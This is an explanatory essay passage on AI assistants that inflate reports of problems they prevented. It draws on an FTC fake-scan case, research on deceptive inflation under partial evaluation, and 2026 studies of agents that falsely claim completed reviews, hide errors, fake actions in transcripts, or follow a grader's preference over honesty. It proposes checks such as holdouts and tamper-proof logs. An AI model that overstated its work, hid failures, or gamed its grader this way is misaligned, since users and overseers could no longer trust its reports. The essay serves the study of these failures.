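The owner can't confirm that she was spared an outage the way a food bank can confirm a donation. The company selling the assistant gains if she believes she was, and a vague danger adds as much to a list of averted problems as a serious one. The list can exaggerate the benefit even if the assistant accurately describes what it did. In the earlier example of a thousand interventions, counting every uneventful one as a success overstated the benefit 3.8-fold.

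Fake security software is the extreme case, because its sellers invent the problems they claim to fix. In March 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, charged two companies based in Cyprus, Restoro and Reimage, with using fake Microsoft Windows pop-ups to frighten people, especially older people, into buying computer repairs (FTC, 2024). The pop-ups led to a scan that reported problems "regardless of the actual health of the computer", according to SecurityWeek's *Tech Support Firms Agree to $26M FTC Settlement Over Fake Services*.

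Customers paid $27 to $58 for software to fix the supposed problems. According to the FTC's notice to consumers (2024), the companies often then said the software couldn't fix the problems and recommended a technician for another $199 to $499. The companies agreed to pay $26 million, and the FTC has announced refunds of more than $25.5 million. The settlement also bars them from misrepresenting security or performance problems.

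A customer whose computer ran normally after the repair had no reason to suspect anything, since it would also have run normally if the software had removed a real virus. The simplest way to expose such a scan is to run it on a computer known to be healthy. A consumer group could test an assistant the same way, by setting up online shops whose hosts renew certificates reliably and counting how many outages the assistant claims to have prevented.

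A ban on inventing problems would not stop milder exaggeration. For example, an assistant might report that it averted an outage every time it renews a certificate. Each certificate really was about to expire, and the assistant exaggerates only the chance that nobody else would have renewed it.

### How training can reward a good impression

Reports can be inflated even when the company is honest. Developers often train models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare examples of a model's work and training makes the model produce more of what they prefer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes mathematically what can happen when those people see only part of the work.

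Call the true value of the work *G*, and the value an evaluator expects from what she can see *G*<sub>obs</sub>. She can err in two directions:

overestimation error = max(0, *G*<sub>obs</sub> − *G*)

underestimation error = max(0, *G* − *G*<sub>obs</sub>)

Lang and colleagues use these errors to compare a model's behavior with the best possible behavior. A model shows *deceptive inflation* if it increases the average overestimation error and its work looks better as a result. It shows *overjustification* if it reduces the average underestimation error but does less valuable work. They prove that if the behavior that looks best to the evaluator is not the best behavior, a model trained to look best must show one or both. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator.

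They illustrate both problems with an agent that installs software while the evaluator sees only a log. In the first example, the agent can hide error messages. If the log doesn't mention a program, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error.

Suppose the installation works half the time. Using invented values, a success scores 10 points, a visible failure scores −5, a hidden failure scores −6 because the user discovers it later, and not trying scores 0. An evaluator who finds nothing in the log thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a hidden failure, so she gives that log an expected score of −0.6.

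| | How good it looks | How good it is |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent shows errors** | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| **Agent hides errors** | 4.7 | 2.0 |

Training on her preferences would teach the agent to hide errors. She would prefer the honest agent only if she believed that a log with no errors meant a hidden failure more than 83 percent of the time.

The second example is closer to prevention, because a successful installation leaves no message unless the agent turns on detailed logging. Suppose the installation always works and is worth 10 points to the user, but having to read the long log subtracts 2. If the evaluator thinks a log with no message is equally likely to mean a success or no attempt, a quiet success looks worth 5 and a documented one looks worth 8. Training would then favor the documented version even though the quiet one is really worth 10, which is an example of overjustification.

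Trusting the agent more doesn't solve the problem. If the evaluator thinks silence means success 90 percent of the time, a quiet installation looks worth 9 to her, but so does doing nothing. In the experiments by Lang and colleagues, the agent skipped the installation once the evaluator trusted silence enough. Developers of a preventive assistant face the same problem. Giving credit for nights without reports also rewards an idle assistant, while an assistant that gets credit only for reports learns to write more of them.

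One remedy is to use a training method that accounts for what evaluators can't see. In four small tests, standard training never produced the best behavior, while the adjusted method produced it in three, one of them apparently by luck. But the adjusted method requires developers to know what evaluators believe when a log shows nothing, which is hard to determine outside a simple example.

The mathematics also doesn't cover an agent that describes its own results to the evaluator, as an assistant does when it reports an averted outage. Lang and colleagues mention this kind of self-description as an additional problem.

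### Agents that overstate their work

Several studies from 2026 compare what agents reported with records of what they did, which doesn't require judging motives. *MCAIR* (2026), for example, treats a false report of completion as a mismatch between the report and the record, not as proof that the agent meant to deceive. An agent that took a shortcut and clearly disclosed it has reported faithfully.

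In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on 12 models to review collections of files, for example for security flaws in a billing service. The models could fit all the files into their working memory. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file.

In 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs, the agent missed at least one file completely. It falsely claimed a complete review in 52.8 percent of those runs, didn't mention the gap in another 27.5 percent, and admitted it in only 19.6 percent. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent of the planted defects, compared with 32 percent for agents that had opened every file. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand thorough work, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims,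 so the rates would be lower for many everyday jobs.

Coding agents also make unsupported claims in everyday reports. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from real sessions with developers and found that 37 percent contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or didn't support.

They also analyzed 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 69 percent of these, the agent had overstated its success, often after doing real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the result to the wrong place and delivered the requested update only after the user questioned the report. In another 7 percent, the agent had presented an unproven cause as fact. These cases are the most similar to an agent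 claiming it prevented a problem, which is also a claim about cause and effect.

Users needed an average of 4.3 further messages to sort out a disputed claim. Yang and colleagues found dissatisfaction in 40 percent of users' messages in these cases, compared with 18 percent of messages from other sessions. An assistant can therefore lose goodwill by inflating a report, but only if the user finds out. A developer soon notices that a program still crashes, but a shop owner who reads about an imaginary outage will probably never learn that it was made up.

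Using another AI to grade the reports may not solve this. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined agents that claimed success when the system's final state showed otherwise. On one set of tasks involving personal apps, such claims accounted for 75.8 percent of failures among agents that explicitly said when they had finished. AI judges took longer and more complex sequences of actions as evidence of success. Buell and Norton found something similar in people, who valued a travel site more when they could see the work it was doing.

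These studies show that agents often overstate their work, but not why. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training rewards the appearance of completion, but they did not test this. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested the closely related idea that a model's honesty depends on what it thinks its *grader*, the automated process that scores its work, will reward.

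The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. For one copy, the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. For the other, the documents said the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest with a supervisor.

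| | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| **Early version broke its promise** | 40% | 24% |
| **Late version broke its promise** | 87% | 9% |

The late version mostly did what it believed the grader wanted, even when it believed OpenAI's leaders wanted the opposite. The effect also grew after developers trained a model to cheat on tests. In gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, the average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

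This is good evidence that training can make honesty depend on what a model expects to be rewarded. The tested versions had no safety training, so the results don't show how the released o3 would behave, and no version had to report an averted problem. But if graders praised impressive accounts of prevention without checking them, a model like the late version would probably learn to produce them.

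Rewarding models for admitting failure may help. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI reported reducing o3's false claims about its actions by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for saying it couldn't do them. But the later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6 percent of their incomplete reviews.

A holdout would allow developers to reward accurate claims about prevention as well. Before each case, the assistant would state the probability that a problem is coming. In the cases where chance then keeps it from acting, the developers would see what happened and apply a penalty:

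penalty = (stated probability − outcome)²

An assistant's warnings can be tested on a holdout, a set of cases where it states the probability of a problem but doesn't act to prevent it. The penalty is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the problem occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose such problems occur 30 percent of the time. An assistant that always says 90 percent gets an average penalty of 0.57, while one that always says 30 percent gets 0.21, the lowest possible for a fixed probability. Exaggerating the danger would then count against the assistant, however convincing its reports were. The assistant must not know in advance which cases are in the holdout, or it could give honest probabilities only there.

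### What developers say they require

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, says that an assistant should be explicit when it can't fulfill an instruction. To limit the harm from an assistant's mistakes, it suggests measures that include expressing uncertainty, controlling side effects and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions. An assistant that follows this advice would tell the shop owner that it can't rule out a renewal by the host.

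OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a commitment to optimize responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time in the product that doesn't benefit the user. A stream of reports designed to keep an owner paying would break that commitment.

These statements describe how OpenAI intends its models to behave, and it acknowledges that they don't yet fully do so. Developers have begun to measure the problem. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's published assessments of its Claude 5 models include a score for false claims of completion, and that OpenAI's assessment of GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the model's misaligned behaviors in coding work. A score for completion claims wouldn't show whether an assistant that accurately reports a renewal then exaggerates what the renewal prevented.

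### Telling a report from a promotion

The evidence so far suggests four conditions for an honest report of an averted problem:

- It says how likely the problem was, and on what evidence.
- It counts needless and harmful interventions as well as successful ones.
- The user can check it without relying on the assistant's word.
- It helps with a decision that the user has to make.

The table shows how they apply to the fake Windows scan and to the two reports of the same renewal, one with only a claim to have prevented an outage and one with the expiry dates and the host's failed attempts.

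| | Fake Windows scan | "I prevented an outage" | Dates and the host's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Says how likely the problem was** | No | No | Yes, "probably" |
| **Counts needless and harmful interventions** | No | No | No, it covers one renewal |
| **User can check it** | No | No | Yes |
| **Helps with a decision** | Only a decision to buy | No | Yes, whether to get the host's renewals fixed |

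The scan shows why the last condition isn't enough by itself. A seller can always give people a decision to make, so the report also has to include evidence that could lead them to say no. The better of the two renewal reports can't meet the second condition, because you can't tell from one renewal how often the assistant acts needlessly, so that information belongs in a summary.

Suppose the assistant made 40 unasked changes in a month, and the rates from the example of a thousand interventions apply. Problems would have followed 12 of the changes if it had done nothing, and they followed two. A promotional summary would announce that the assistant had prevented 38 problems. An honest one could read:

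> Last month I made 40 changes you hadn't asked for, and problems followed two of them. Judging by similar cases where I did nothing, about 10 of the changes prevented a problem, and most of the others were probably unnecessary. Changes to delivery settings were needed least often. Should I ask you before making those?

The owner can use this to withdraw one permission and keep the rest. Like Jeff's most successful announcement, the summary gives her information she can act on. She can't check the comparison with other cases herself, so the company would have to publish its method or let an outside auditor examine the data.

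An assistant could meet all four conditions and still promote itself by choosing when to act. If it renews a certificate a month early, the host still has many chances to step in, so the assistant can claim only a small chance of having averted an outage. If it waits until half an hour before the certificate expires, it can claim that it probably averted one, and support the claim with accurate dates and a real error message. Waiting also increases the risk that the renewal fails too late to try again. Companies that promote rescuers, like those Repenning and Sterman described, create the same incentive to wait.

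Counting averted problems therefore rewards the wrong behavior, even if the count is exact. A company should judge its assistant by how many outages its users have compared with similar shops that don't use it. Early renewals then count at least as much as late ones. A report to the owner can still include the number of averted problems, but developers shouldn't train the assistant to increase it.

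### Full records and few notices

A report that meets all these conditions could bury the user in probabilities, log entries and admissions of needless work. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who meets an adviser for an hour a week and could explain the past week's work in 15 minutes, leaving the rest for planning. If the student spends the whole hour on the past week, the adviser learns more about the work but has no time left to guide it. An assistant that documents every renewal at length would look conscientious but waste its user's time in the same way.

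The record can be complete without the owner having to read it, because most items can wait for a short summary that links to the evidence. To keep the assistant from picking only flattering items, the company could set rules for what the summary includes before anyone knows the results. For example, the summary might include every failure and five interventions chosen at random.

Software can check the full record for her. Yang and colleagues built a program called FaithDetector that compares each claim in an agent's report with the record of its work. It caught 87 percent of the unfaithful claims in their sample, and 91 percent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same AI model caught only 60 percent when given a general request to find unfaithful claims. FaithDetector could be too strict. In one case, it rejected a reasonable claim that an installation had created a file, because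 the agent hadn't looked for the file afterward.

Such checks work only if the agent can't alter the record. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, into OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear signs of faked actions. The software that runs the assistant should therefore write the log, and the assistant shouldn't be able to edit it.

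Even a tamper-proof log records only what happened. A checking program could confirm that the assistant renewed the certificate at 9:14 and that the host's last two attempts had failed. To check the word "probably", it would also need results from shops where the assistant didn't renew the certificate.
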